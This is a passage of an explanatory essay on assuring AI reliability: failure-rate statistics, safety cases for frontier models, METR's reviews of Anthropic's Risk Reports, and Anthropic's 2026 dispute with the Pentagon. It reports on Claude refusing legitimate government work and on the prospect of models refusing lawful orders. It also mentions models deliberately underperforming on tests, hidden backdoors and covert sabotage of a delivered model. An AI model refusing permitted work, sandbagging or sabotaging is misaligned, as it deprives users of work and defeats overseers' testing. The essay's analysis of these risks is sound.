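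At a constant failure rate of λ per hour, the chance of n hours without a failure is e^(-λn), which falls to 5 percent when λn is about 3. If testers see no failures in n hours, they can therefore be 95 percent confident that the rate is below 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

| Failure rate to rule out, per hour | Failure-free hours needed | One system running nonstop | 1,000 copies running nonstop |
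|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 4 months | 3 hours |
| 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 34 years | 12.5 days |
| 1 in 10 million | 30 million | 3,400 years | 3.4 years |
| 1 in a billion | 3 billion | 340,000 years | 340 years |

A single failure during the test would increase the hours needed, and a change to the software would strictly mean starting again.

In 1993 Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA argued in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* that no statistical method can avoid these numbers. Running two versions of a program, written by separate teams, would make failures rare enough only if the versions failed almost independently. If each fails once in 100,000 hours, and their failures are fully independent, both will fail in the same hour only once in 10 billion hours. But if one failure in 1,000 is common to both versions,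 both will fail together once in 100 million hours, which is ten times too often. Experiments had already shown that separately written programs tend to fail on the same inputs. Measuring how often this happens at such low rates would take about as many hours as testing the whole system directly.

A company that used one language model to check another would face the same difficulty. Models trained on much the same text may well make the same mistakes, and a few thousand trials could not show that they never share a disastrous one.

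Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini reached a similar conclusion the same year in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*. They calculated that if a system has run for t hours without failing, and testers know nothing else about it, the chance that it will run for another s hours without failing is t/(t + s). After 1,000 failure-free hours, the chance of ten more is 99 percent, but the chance of another 1,000 is only 50 percent. They also considered other evidence, such as mathematical proofs, careful development and the record of earlier products. All of it can justify more confidence, but they did not think it could support a figure like 10^-9, even when combined. Aviation's design assurance levels do not require such a figure for software.

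One advantage AI agents have over aircraft is that a company can run thousands of copies cheaply. If an agent does 100,000 tasks a day, thirty days without a disaster would show, with 95 percent confidence, that disasters happen in fewer than one task in a million. This holds only if someone would have noticed a disaster, future tasks resemble past ones, and the company keeps the same model.

### Work that needs no such figure

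Most users of AI agents can argue that they do not need aviation's standard. Suppose a repair takes a programmer two hours, and an agent gets it right half the time. If checking the agent's patch takes 15 minutes, the programmer spends an average of 75 minutes per repair (15 on the check plus half of the two hours), which saves more than a third of the time. Demanding proof that mistakes almost never happen would be wasteful when a mistake sets the user back only a few minutes.

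This is a good argument where checks are easy to run and catch nearly all errors, but the METR study suggests that passing the tests is often not enough. Suppose a project's tests accept every correct patch and one in ten incorrect patches. If an agent is right half the time, 9 percent of the patches that pass will be wrong. On harder repairs, where the agent is right only one time in ten, 47 percent will be wrong, even with the same tests. People may therefore rely on the tests most for difficult work, where a pass is the weakest evidence that a patch is correct.

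The stakes also depend on what the agent has permission to do. An agent that proposes patches for a person to review can waste that person's time, but if it has permission to change a hospital's live database, it can harm patients before anybody checks its work. Its SWE-bench Verified score would be the same in both jobs. The argument from low stakes fails for a weapon that selects and attacks its own targets. Anthropic told the Pentagon that its models were not reliable enough for that use.

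## Safety cases for frontier AI models

A company that is about to release a language model may need to know whether the model could help an amateur break into a power company's computers. No single test score, such as how often the model repairs software correctly, can settle that. From about 2024, AI developers and British officials began to address such questions about "frontier" models, the most capable general-purpose ones, with safety cases. These are the structured arguments that Britain already required for oil platforms and military aircraft.

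### How developers adopted the idea

*Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) is one of the first detailed examples. The team worked at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation, and the UK's AI Safety Institute, renamed the AI Security Institute in 2025. They did not think anyone could yet write a full safety case covering every risk throughout a model's life, so they wrote a template for one kind of risk.

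The leading companies adopted safety cases to different degrees. Google DeepMind's September 2025 framework called for safety case reviews before releasing a model with certain dangerous capabilities. OpenAI's April 2025 framework instead called for reports on a model's capabilities and safeguards, for an internal group to review before the company's leaders decided.

Anthropic has changed its approach most visibly. Its first Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), in 2023, committed the company to pausing development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place in time, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. In October 2024 the company replaced fixed tests with an "affirmative case" that a model was far enough from a dangerous capability, and credited safety case methods as an inspiration.

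Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect on July 8 and was still listed as the current version on December 2 (Anthropic, 2026). It recommends that every frontier developer make a "strong argument" that catastrophic risks are under control, but Anthropic does not commit to meeting that standard regardless of what its competitors do. Anthropic does commit to publishing a Risk Report every three to six months, with its evidence, its protections and its reasons for thinking that the benefits justify the risks. Like "Risk Case", the name Haddon-Cave proposed after the Nimrod accident, "Risk Report" has the advantage of not implying that the system is safe.

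Holden Karnofsky, who led the 2026 rewrite, defends it in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He points out that Anthropic had always been free to revise the policy. But he concedes that people could easily have thought the company had bound itself to pause, and that "Anthropic is responsible for that".

### The cyber template, claim by claim

Goemans and colleagues use an inability argument, which holds that, even without safeguards, a model cannot help enough with a particular harm to pose an unacceptable risk. The argument does not require the model to behave well, because a model willing to help a criminal is still harmless in this respect if its help is useless.

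The main example concerns a "technical non-expert" who wants to find and exploit weaknesses in critical national infrastructure. The developer has to show that the model cannot raise this person to the level of a "cybersecurity apprentice". The tests are "capture the flag" challenges, in which the solver must break into a practice system and retrieve a hidden string of characters.

| Claim | Evidence | Weakest link |
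|---|---|---|
| The model poses no unacceptable cyber risk | All the claims below | Nobody has agreed what "unacceptable" means |
| New kinds of attack will not cause unacceptable harm | Monitoring, a plan for revising the safety case, and an emergency plan for taking the model offline | Harm may spread before the company reacts, and withdrawing a model is expensive |
| The developer has identified the most relevant known threats | Research on threats, checked by outside experts | Governments keep some methods of attack secret |
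| The model cannot raise a non-expert to apprentice level | Scores below the apprentice's on the challenges | The scores mean little if any claim below is false |
| The challenges and pass marks are realistic | Experiments with people at each skill level, and expert opinion | Evaluators may choose tasks that the model does badly, and volunteers may not act like real attackers |
| The tests cover the ways an attacker would use the model | Expert advice on whether to test the model alone, with supervision or with human users | An attacker may combine the model with tools that nobody tested |
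| The testers obtained the model's best performance | Records of the tests, independent review, and extra training on similar tasks | Hostile states may have better training data, or the model may underperform on purpose |

Suppose non-experts with a search engine solve 10 of 100 challenges, apprentices solve 40, and the model solves 22. The claim appears to hold because the model scores below the apprentices. But after someone gives the model a web browser and better instructions and trains it on a few hundred solved examples, it solves 45. The first result was accurate, but it depended on the testers' effort as well as the model's ability. Goemans and colleagues therefore suggest a cautious pass mark. In this example it might be 20 instead of 40, and the model would have failed the first test with its score of 22.

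They also recommend that developers concentrate on the easiest attacks, arguing that a model that cannot help with those is unlikely to help with harder ones. This inference is less reliable for language models than for people. People usually learn the basics first, but models' abilities are uneven, so a model might fail to guide a beginner through a simple attack and still spot a subtle flaw in a large program.

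The template assumes, without evidence, that the developer has considered every relevant aspect of the tasks and every main reason why a model might underperform. It also treats each claim as either true or false. If a case needs ten independent claims to be true, and the developer is 95 percent sure of each, the chance that all ten are true is 0.95^10, or about 60 percent. The model may still be harmless if one of them is false, but the argument would no longer support that conclusion. Goemans and colleagues acknowledge this problem and suggest assigning probabilities to claims in future.

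An inability argument also stops holding as models improve, and in biology this has largely happened for the strongest models. Anthropic reports that its Fable 5 model can outperform experts on some highly complex biological tasks, so the company relies on safeguards that block dangerous requests.

### Compared with an engineering safety case

| | Engineering safety case | Cyber template | Anthropic's Risk Reports |
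|---|---|---|---|
| Defined use | A stated application in a stated environment | Release of a model, with details for the developer to add | All public models and some internal ones, for almost any use |
| Hazard list | Ways the system could cause harm in that use | Combinations of attacker, method and target | Four catastrophic threats: two kinds of chemical or biological weapons work, misaligned AI, and automated research |
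| Tolerable-risk figure | Often a number, such as a failure rate per hour | None; the developer argues that the risk is not "unacceptable" | None; ratings such as "very low" and "low" |
| Independent reviewer | Usually a regulator or independent assessor | Outside review as one form of evidence | Compulsory only in some circumstances |
| Power to stop deployment | A regulator or certifying authority can refuse approval | The developer, under its emergency plan | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, with some duties to delay |

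Whether a system has a defined use matters most, because its hazards depend on how it is used. *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025), which adapts assurance to defence, limits its main claim to a system "operating within its defined scope". By contrast, *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) sketches an inability argument for a model that many people can use in open-ended ways. It covers only a few catastrophic capabilities, and the paper does not claim that such a case would be sufficient even for near-future models.

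Anthropic's list of threats is also short. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz finds it odd that Anthropic's August 2026 report leaves cyberattacks out of its core threats. Readers who know the institute's template might expect cyberattacks to be included.

The lack of a risk figure is easier to defend. Goemans and colleagues think that deriving one from test scores would suggest a precision that nobody can achieve. Littlewood and Strigini held a similar view about software failure rates. Without a figure, though, "low" risk can mean almost anything. Two executives could approve the same report, one taking "low" to mean one catastrophe in 100 years and the other one in a million years. The chance of at least one catastrophe in the next decade is nearly 10 percent at the first rate and one in 100,000 at the second.

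If Anthropic has a clear lead over its competitors, it promises to delay a "highly capable" model until it has a strong safety argument. If all competitors with such models can make strong safety arguments, it promises to match their precautions, delaying if necessary. It says it may also pause in other cases. Anthropic set these conditions because it believes a careful developer that paused alone would let less careful ones set the pace. That may be true, but an offshore regulator can reject a platform's safety case regardless of how safe neighbouring platforms are.

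### Khlaaf's criticism

Heidy Khlaaf, a safety engineer at the AI Now Institute, a policy research organisation, helped write the 2021 safety case templates for autonomous systems that Goemans and colleagues drew on. In a 2023 paper, Khlaaf tried to realign the vocabulary of AI risk with that of safety engineering, and proposed starting with an operational design domain, a description of the conditions in which a system is meant to work.

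Engineers need to know how a system will be used before they can properly list its hazards, then estimate how often each will cause harm, and then compare the result with a limit. For example, the danger of a drone labelling an ambulance as a truck depends on whether a gun crew fires at trucks. A test of whether a model can answer questions about hacking includes none of these steps.

Khlaaf and Myers West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, extend the criticism to the armed forces. They argue that AI companies and "AI safety" organisations have taken over decisions about how much risk the public should bear, and have justified high risk tolerances by citing an arms race and speculative threats to humanity's existence. They accuse both groups of "safety revisionism", which means replacing established safety methods and terms with vague ones. In their view, this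 speeds up the military use of AI by lowering the standards for safety and security. They want general-purpose models in defence to meet the same thresholds as any other safety-critical system.

A procurement officer could misunderstand what a safety case covers even if nobody lied. Suppose a company offers a model for identifying targets from a drone, along with a safety case showing that the model cannot help beginners attack a power station. An officer who knows safety cases from aircraft might expect this one to cover the risk of mistaking an ambulance for a target. It would not, and the model would enter service with less evidence behind it than ordinary parts of the drone, such as the battery.

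It is harder to show that borrowed terms have lowered a military threshold. The clearest recent pressure on Pentagon testing came from Hegseth's January 2026 strategy, which put speed first without using the vocabulary of safety cases. Khlaaf and Myers West have a stronger argument about who decides what level of risk is acceptable. Goemans and colleagues leave that decision outside their template, and under Anthropic's policy, Anthropic mostly makes it itself.

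Safety engineers have also objected to how narrow the new cases are. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) points out that an engineering safety case runs from a system's development to its retirement. The cyber template mainly supports the decision to release a model, although its revision plan covers part of what happens afterwards.

### Assuring the system around the model

Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby, who developed Assurance 2.0, suggested another approach in 2024. They distinguished a "trustworthy" perspective, in which engineers seek assurance about the AI itself, from a "dependability" perspective, in which they try to depend on the AI as little as possible. Goemans and colleagues summarise the dependability perspective as using simpler systems to oversee and safeguard the AI.

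A shop might use an AI agent to handle refunds. The developer could try to show that the model never grants an improper refund, but this would require evidence about every story a customer might invent. Alternatively, the developer could write a short conventional program that rejects any refund above £50 and any second refund on the same order. Engineers can test that program thoroughly, and perhaps even prove it correct, and its limits hold whatever the model does. The shop may still pay some improper refunds, but it can lose no more than £50 per order.

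A short program can check a refund because a refund has an amount and an order number, but it can't decide whether a chemistry answer would help someone make a weapon. Companies therefore use another trained model to filter the answers, and that filter needs assurance too. Bloomfield and Rushby accept that many systems need both perspectives.

The section on misaligned AI in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) looks much like an engineering safety case. Its eight numbered claims combine different kinds of argument. One, an inability argument, is that models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. Another, about the model's trustworthiness, is that hidden, severe misalignment throughout its behaviour is very unlikely. Others are that safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe if the model did misbehave.

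### The developers' reply

Developers can fairly answer that a general-purpose model has no fixed use. The same model may write poems, check contracts and repair software, so its developers cannot list every hazard in advance. Goemans and colleagues add that even an imperfect safety case makes developers reason more rigorously and lets critics see where they disagree. Without one, a company would still release its models based on test results, but outsiders could not examine the reasoning that connected those results to safety.

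The first part of this reply is a valid excuse for the developer but not for the customer. A hospital or an army has a particular use in mind, and can write a safety case for that use that includes the developer's evidence. The second part is convincing as long as readers remember that the argument is partial. But a bad safety case can be worse than none, as the Nimrod's was. So whether safety cases for AI help depends heavily on who reads them and what those readers can do.

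### What outside reviewers found

METR, the nonprofit that measures time horizons, has reviewed Anthropic's risk documents, beginning with its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). A later review examines an inability argument in the February 2026 Risk Report. Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 could not automate AI research, and that the risk of a catastrophe from automated research was therefore very low.

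Most of Anthropic's automated tests had become so easy that they no longer distinguished between strong models, so the argument rested mainly on a survey of 16 employees. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* explains that the crucial question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools. The lowest available answer was "Unlikely", defined as a chance below 50 percent, so an employee who put the chance at 45 percent would have given the same answer as one who put it at one in a thousand.

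Five employees first gave a higher answer, and Anthropic asked them to clarify. It then reported that none of the 16 believed the model met the threshold, but one of the five had never directly answered the question. METR (2026) considered this a significant fault in the original report and expected Anthropic to correct it.

METR judged the report's own evidence inadequate. It still agreed that the risk was very low, but it relied on other evidence, including its own tests and months of public use without credible reports that the model had automated a dangerous field of research. Readers who checked only whether the conclusion was right would have missed the weakness in the report's evidence, and the same kind of survey could easily support a wrong conclusion about a stronger model. Anthropic itself had written that ruling out the threshold required assessments "more subjective than we would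 like", and gave this as a reason for writing separate reports on sabotage (Anthropic, 2026).

The August report led to a dispute over how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Anthropic's policy sets its threshold for automated research partly at a doubling of the rate of AI progress. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the company told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, the company gave a best estimate just below two and said it was plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators.

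"Not yet by a factor of 2" was a fair description of the best estimate, but it did not show how close that estimate was to 2. METR later used benchmark scores to estimate an acceleration of about 1.9, with a range of 1.5 to 2.8 from uncertainty in the scores alone. Such estimates cannot establish whether the company was above or below 2. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) reports that Ajeya Cotra of METR went further, writing that the "dramatic acceleration" threshold seemed to have been crossed.

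The threshold also affects whether outsiders must check the report. The policy requires outside review when Anthropic concludes that a model has crossed the threshold and the public report omits information that reviewers would consider important. The company's trust can also request a review. So if Anthropic judges that a model falls just short of the threshold, the policy may not automatically require outsiders to check that judgement.

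Anthropic invited outside evaluators anyway. Its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a METR team was getting access like an employee's, and said that evaluators should not own shares in the company they assess. This is much closer scrutiny than the Nimrod safety case received. But Anthropic could veto both the review of the February report and the October review of its misalignment claims, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). It redacted nothing from either. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), it redacted most of the evidence that the reviewers had found most informative, to avoid helping competitors.

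METR published all these reviews after the models were in use, so none could have prevented a release. The clearest example of a changed decision came from inside Anthropic, which in 2025 applied its stronger "ASL-3" protections to Claude Opus 4 although it was unsure whether the model had crossed the relevant threshold, according to gentic.news. An inability argument ought to work this way, with the company taking precautions when it cannot show that the model is incapable.

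Those protections later turned out to have a gap. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the filters had been missing from the contractor chats for eleven months. A security blogger's commentary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), adds that Anthropic had not noticed earlier and that it retroactively raised its risk rating for known chemical and biological weapons, though not above "low". Better vocabulary would not have found the gap, but an engineer could have checked directly whether the filters covered all the traffic they were supposed to cover, which was true of few other claims in the argument.

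## Anthropic and the Pentagon: "reliable" models and "trusted" suppliers

Under its scaling policy, Anthropic mostly decides for itself how much risk from its models is acceptable. In 2026 it fell out with the Pentagon over who should decide that for military uses of Claude. Anthropic said that AI models were not reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon said that it could not trust Anthropic. These claims are independent, since one is about the models and the other is about the company that supplies them.

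### From contract terms to a blacklist

The fullest account of the dispute is the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), issued on August 27 by Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. Neither side disputed most of its facts. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. After 18 months of vetting, the Pentagon cleared Anthropic to support Top Secret projects, and in July 2025 it awarded the company an agreement worth up to $200 million. Throughout, Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

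That fall the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop its restrictions and accept a clause allowing "all lawful uses". Hegseth's January 2026 strategy then required an "any lawful use" clause in every contract for AI services. Such a clause stops the supplier from forbidding lawful uses, though it would not legalise an unlawful attack. The remaining limits on an autonomous weapon would be the law and the Pentagon's weapons directive, which the Pentagon can rewrite.

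Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, spent three months exchanging emails and draft contract language with Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering. On February 24 Hegseth met Amodei, praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable". He also gave the company until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept the clause. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions.

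Amodei refused in public on February 26. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving some six months to phase it out. Hegseth announced the designation about an hour later and told every company that did business with the military to end all commercial activity with Anthropic. He made the formal determination on March 3.

### What "not reliable enough" left out

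Amodei (2026), in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, wrote that frontier AI systems were "simply not reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons". He defined such weapons as ones that choose and attack their targets with no human involved, so he did specify the function that the systems were not reliable enough to perform.

An engineer would also want the operating conditions, a period of time or number of uses, and a probability of failure. Amodei gave none of these, and he did not say what failure rate would be acceptable. Operating conditions matter because finding warships on the open sea is much easier than picking out a target in a crowded market, and a model might be good enough for one task and far too unreliable for the other. Anthropic's *Statement on the comments from Secretary of War Pete Hegseth*, published the next day, repeated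 the claim without adding any figures.

The company may have given the Pentagon better evidence in private. According to Lin's order, Amodei explained in emails that Anthropic based its view on Claude's training and testing, and on its knowledge of the models' "capabilities, edge cases, and failure modes". Lin did not mention a failure rate.

In Amodei's defence, a warning against using a product needs less precision than a promise that it works. Whoever wants to field a weapon has to show that it is reliable, and the Pentagon's weapons directive already requires realistic testing. Anthropic could have said that nobody had shown frontier models to be reliable enough for such weapons or, in Tate's terms, that the models were not assured for that use. That claim would have been more modest and harder to dispute.

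Anthropic's case also rested only partly on reliability. Amodei objected to mass domestic surveillance mainly because it was "incompatible with democratic values". Anthropic did warn the Pentagon that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended, but a more accurate model would make mass surveillance more effective, which Amodei feared. By contrast, he thought fully autonomous weapons might "prove critical" to national defence, and he offered to help make the models reliable enough. Better models could therefore have ended only the disagreement about weapons.

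### What the Pentagon wanted from a supplier

The Pentagon wanted a supplier that would not restrict or interrupt a lawful operation. Hegseth told Anthropic that other vendors "would never hold any veto power" over the department. In a March 2 memo, Michael argued that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during a battle, and that the model might contain hidden biases or backdoors.

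Michael also gave reasons for distrusting the company itself. He wrote that it had insisted on restrictive terms, behaved in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press", questioned the use of Claude in a military operation, and demanded "an approval role in the operational decision chain". He later explained that the last complaint referred to a meeting on December 4 where, by his account, Anthropic's leaders said the Pentagon would have to call them in real time if it wanted an exception to one of the restrictions. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had about a minute to decide, which was probably too little time to call a supplier.

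The Pentagon's new complaint concerned purpose, one of Lee and See's three grounds for trust, because the Pentagon and Anthropic wanted different things from Claude. The other two grounds are performance and process. Government customers had praised Claude's performance, and the Pentagon knew as much about how the model worked as it had before.

A supplier's loyalty, or how much it argues over a contract, does not determine how accurate its model is. A loyal supplier can still deliver a model that labels ambulances as trucks. Anthropic's security clearance, like the Pentagon's accreditation of "trusted" chip suppliers, was an approval of the company and did not show how well its product worked, and losing the Pentagon's trust did not make Claude less accurate.

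### Lin's ruling for Anthropic

In the lawsuit, Anthropic rebutted the claim that it could switch Claude off during a battle. Its executives testified in writing that a deployed model does not change by itself, and that the company cannot access, alter or shut down the model on the Pentagon's systems, or see the Pentagon's prompts. To change Claude, Anthropic has to train a new model, which the Pentagon and outside cloud companies test before the Pentagon approves it. The tests include prompts that imitate the planned uses. This evidence came from an interested party, but the government did not contest it.

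By the summer, the government's lawyers were instead arguing that Anthropic might deliver a "poisoned" new version. They conceded that Claude itself was no riskier than any other "black box" AI model. Lin concluded that the only remaining factor unique to Anthropic was "trust". The government said it could not trust the company "to ensure the integrity of its models".

Lin found no reason to think that a company that had argued openly about a contract would secretly sabotage its product. The government had not shown that its tests were inadequate, and it did not claim that its audit of Claude had found any tampering. An unnamed Anthropic executive had apparently questioned Claude's use in an operation when speaking to another contractor. But Michael did not identify any attempt to stop that use, and Amodei had told the Pentagon before the designation that Anthropic did not object to it.

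The Pentagon's own conduct also weakened its case. On March 4, the day after the formal designation, Michael emailed Amodei that he thought they were "very close" to a deal. Officials later discussed working with Anthropic on Mythos, a model it was offering for cyber defence. Amodei and Lin both thought it contradictory to call the company a security risk while threatening to compel its services. The two positions are not strictly contradictory, because an army has good reason to worry about a supplier it cannot do without. But forcing a suspected saboteur to supply military software would be reckless, so the threat suggests that Hegseth did not expect sabotage.

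Lin ruled that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for its public criticism, and had denied it a chance to respond beforehand. She also found that officials had not followed the rules for such designations. They had not told Congress which milder measures they had considered. The rules also required the risk assessment to come from the under secretary for intelligence, but it came from Michael, who was negotiating the contract and so was hardly independent.

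However, Lin rejected Anthropic's argument that Trump had exceeded the president's powers, and she left the Pentagon free to stop buying Claude by ordinary means.

### The appeals court's ruling for the Pentagon

Hegseth had designated Anthropic under two laws. Lin ruled on Section 3252, which Congress enacted after becoming concerned in 2010 about attacks on military computer systems. The other law was the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. Hickey (2026) explains in *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon’s Supply Chain Risk Determination* that challenges under this act go to the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington.

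In April the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the designation while it considered the case (No. 26-1049). Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* quotes the court's comparison between a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" and judicial interference in how the Pentagon obtains AI during a war. On September 25 the court ruled 2–1 for the Pentagon.

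*Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the majority found "ample support" for the Pentagon's view of the risk. Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, noted that restrictions built into Claude had more than once stopped it from doing tasks government users requested, and that there was a dispute over whether the contract barred the use of Claude in an ongoing military operation overseas. According to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026), Katsas took seriously the "deeply sobering prospect" that "overly constrained" models might shut down unexpectedly and cause important operations to fail.

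Training can restrict a model's use independently of contract terms, because it affects which requests the model will refuse, and a trained refusal stays in the model wherever it runs. A static model that Anthropic cannot reach may still refuse an order. The refused tasks are therefore compatible with Lin's finding that Anthropic could not technically enforce its terms on the Pentagon's systems.

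The one incident Lin described was less alarming. In 2025 Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial model instead of the government version. Anthropic worked with the agency to correct the problem, and Lin found no sign that the agency thought the limits were malicious or even negligent. The incident is fair evidence that Claude can refuse legitimate government work, but we can infer little from it about how often the military version would do so.

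The case also depended on the meanings of "manipulate" and "deny". CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), an article from a technology trade group that supported Anthropic in court, explains that the majority took "manipulate" to mean skilfully arranging, operating or controlling something, and "deny" to mean declining to grant or allow something. These definitions concern Anthropic's actions, so the Pentagon did not have to show a hostile motive.

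Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She thought Congress had aimed the law at "intentionally subversive acts, carried out through deceptive means", and she objected to the majority's "sterilized definition". She wrote that a contractor becomes a risk under the majority's reading as soon as it is willing and able to enforce restrictions that the Pentagon considers unreasonable.

| | Section 3252 | The 2018 act |
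|---|---|---|
| Court | Federal district court in San Francisco | Federal appeals court in Washington |
| Who might cause the harm | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What they might do | Sabotage a system, maliciously add unwanted functions, or "otherwise subvert" it | The same two acts, or "extract data, or otherwise manipulate" the product |
| Whether motive matters | Yes, according to Lin | No, according to the majority; yes, according to Henderson |
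| Result | Designation unlawful | Exclusion lawful |

The different statutes explain only part of the disagreement, because both courts also considered free speech and fair procedure and reached opposite conclusions. The D.C. Circuit majority held that the Pentagon had acted because Anthropic refused an essential contract term, not because of its opinions, and that the company had received prompt notice and a fair chance to respond.

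The two courts, however, were reviewing somewhat different conduct. Lin also had to judge Trump's ban and Hegseth's order that military contractors stop all business with Anthropic. The government's lawyers conceded that no statute authorised Hegseth's order, so Lin had stronger evidence of punishment. The D.C. Circuit was reviewing a narrower exclusion from the Pentagon's supply chain, and it deferred more to the Pentagon on national security.

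The litigation continues. On October 13 Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) quotes Anthropic's complaint that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. On November 20, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (Morse, 2026) predicted that the full court would probably agree to rehear the case, because since 2018 it had reversed three major rulings that favoured the executive. The government's appeal in the California case was still open in October, according to *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* (Wilczynski, Farrell and Hefter, 2026).

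### The case for each side

The Pentagon's best argument is that the president and the defence secretary answer to the public for military decisions, while Anthropic's executives do not. A supplier that forbids some lawful uses also leaves commanders unsure what it has forbidden. They need to know before a battle, for example, whether "lethal autonomous warfare" includes a system that fires automatically at incoming missiles and sometimes hits a piloted aircraft, as the Patriot did. Thayer, who filed a brief supporting the Pentagon, argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026) that Lin gave too little weight to this uncertainty.

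This is a convincing reason to buy from somebody else, but a weaker one to declare the supplier a security risk, because the Pentagon could have let the contract lapse and Amodei had repeatedly offered to help it change suppliers. The Pentagon replied that ordinary purchasing rules would not deal with Claude inside other contractors' products. That problem is real, but Michael did not mention it in his memo, and Lin noted that existing rules already limit subcontracts with companies the government has barred.

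The best argument for Anthropic is that a manufacturer should be able to refuse to sell a product for a use it considers unsafe, as long as it does so openly. The Patriot's developers knew that their system misclassified aircraft, and nobody adequately warned the crews. Anthropic told its customer about a weakness before anyone had built a weapon around it. If the government punishes a supplier for giving such a warning, others will have a reason to keep quiet. Lin cited a brief in which 38 people who work in AI warned that the government's actions would discourage professional debate about the technology's dangers.

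That argument is strongest for autonomous weapons, where Anthropic knew its product better than the customer did. It is weaker for surveillance, because an AI company has no special expertise in what the government should be allowed to know about its citizens. The company may still refuse on grounds of conscience.

Both sides also relied on the idea that language models are unpredictable. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that at the hearing in May, Katsas said "the model is still unpredictable" and Rao called it "a fundamental black box". They treated this as a reason to accept Hegseth's decision. But a model that might unexpectedly refuse an order might also unexpectedly choose the wrong target, which is why Anthropic objected to putting one in charge of a weapon. Every supplier's models are also unpredictable, so unpredictability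 cannot by itself justify excluding only Anthropic's.

### Evidence that could have settled the factual claims

Anthropic and the Pentagon could have tested the claim about weapons by agreeing on a drone, a kind of road and a standard of no more than one wrongful attack in 1,000 decisions. Showing with 95 percent confidence that Claude met this standard would take about 3,000 simulated decisions without a mistake. Showing that it fell short might take far fewer, because a system that just met the standard would have less than a one in 6,000 chance of making three or more mistakes in its first 100 decisions. Even a small published trial could therefore have made Anthropic's warning much more persuasive.

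The Pentagon could have tested its fear of refusals in the same way. If it had given the military version of Claude 3,000 lawful requests typical of the planned work and got no refusals, it could have been 95 percent confident that Claude would refuse fewer than one in 1,000 such requests. A few refusals would have been better evidence for its fear than an incident at a health agency. Engineers would call this a question of reliability, because a model that refuses a required task has not performed as required. Anthropic might call the same refusal a safeguard that worked, so the two sides would first have to agree on what Claude was required to do.

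Whether Anthropic could interrupt a battle, as alleged, depended on its access to the computers running the model, and the evidence about static models answered that question. Secret sabotage of a future version is much harder to rule out. If Anthropic hid a restriction that affected one prompt in a million, ten thousand randomly chosen test prompts would have only a 1 percent chance of revealing it. Testers would need about three million for a 95 percent chance. Tests that concentrate on likely military uses would be more likely to find the restriction, but a competent saboteur would try to evade those tests too.

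This is the best technical argument for caring about trust in a supplier. Where testing cannot find every hidden fault, a buyer has to rely partly on the supplier's honesty. But the buyer can reduce that reliance by keeping a version it has already tested, having independent experts inspect how the supplier trained a new one, and making sure another supplier's model can take over. Courthouse News reported that Anthropic's lawyer, Kelly Dunbar, argued at the May hearing that the Pentagon could deal with doubts about its tests through its decisions on buying new models, without a blacklist. Nothing in the record before Lin showed that officials had seriously considered such measures.

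### Whether clearer words would have helped

More precise language could have narrowed the dispute about weapons. Anthropic could have offered a restriction that ended once a weapon passed agreed tests for a stated use, judged by an independent laboratory. The Pentagon would have known how to get the restriction lifted, and nobody would have had to telephone Anthropic during an operation. Michael's "very close" email suggests the negotiators still thought they could find acceptable wording.

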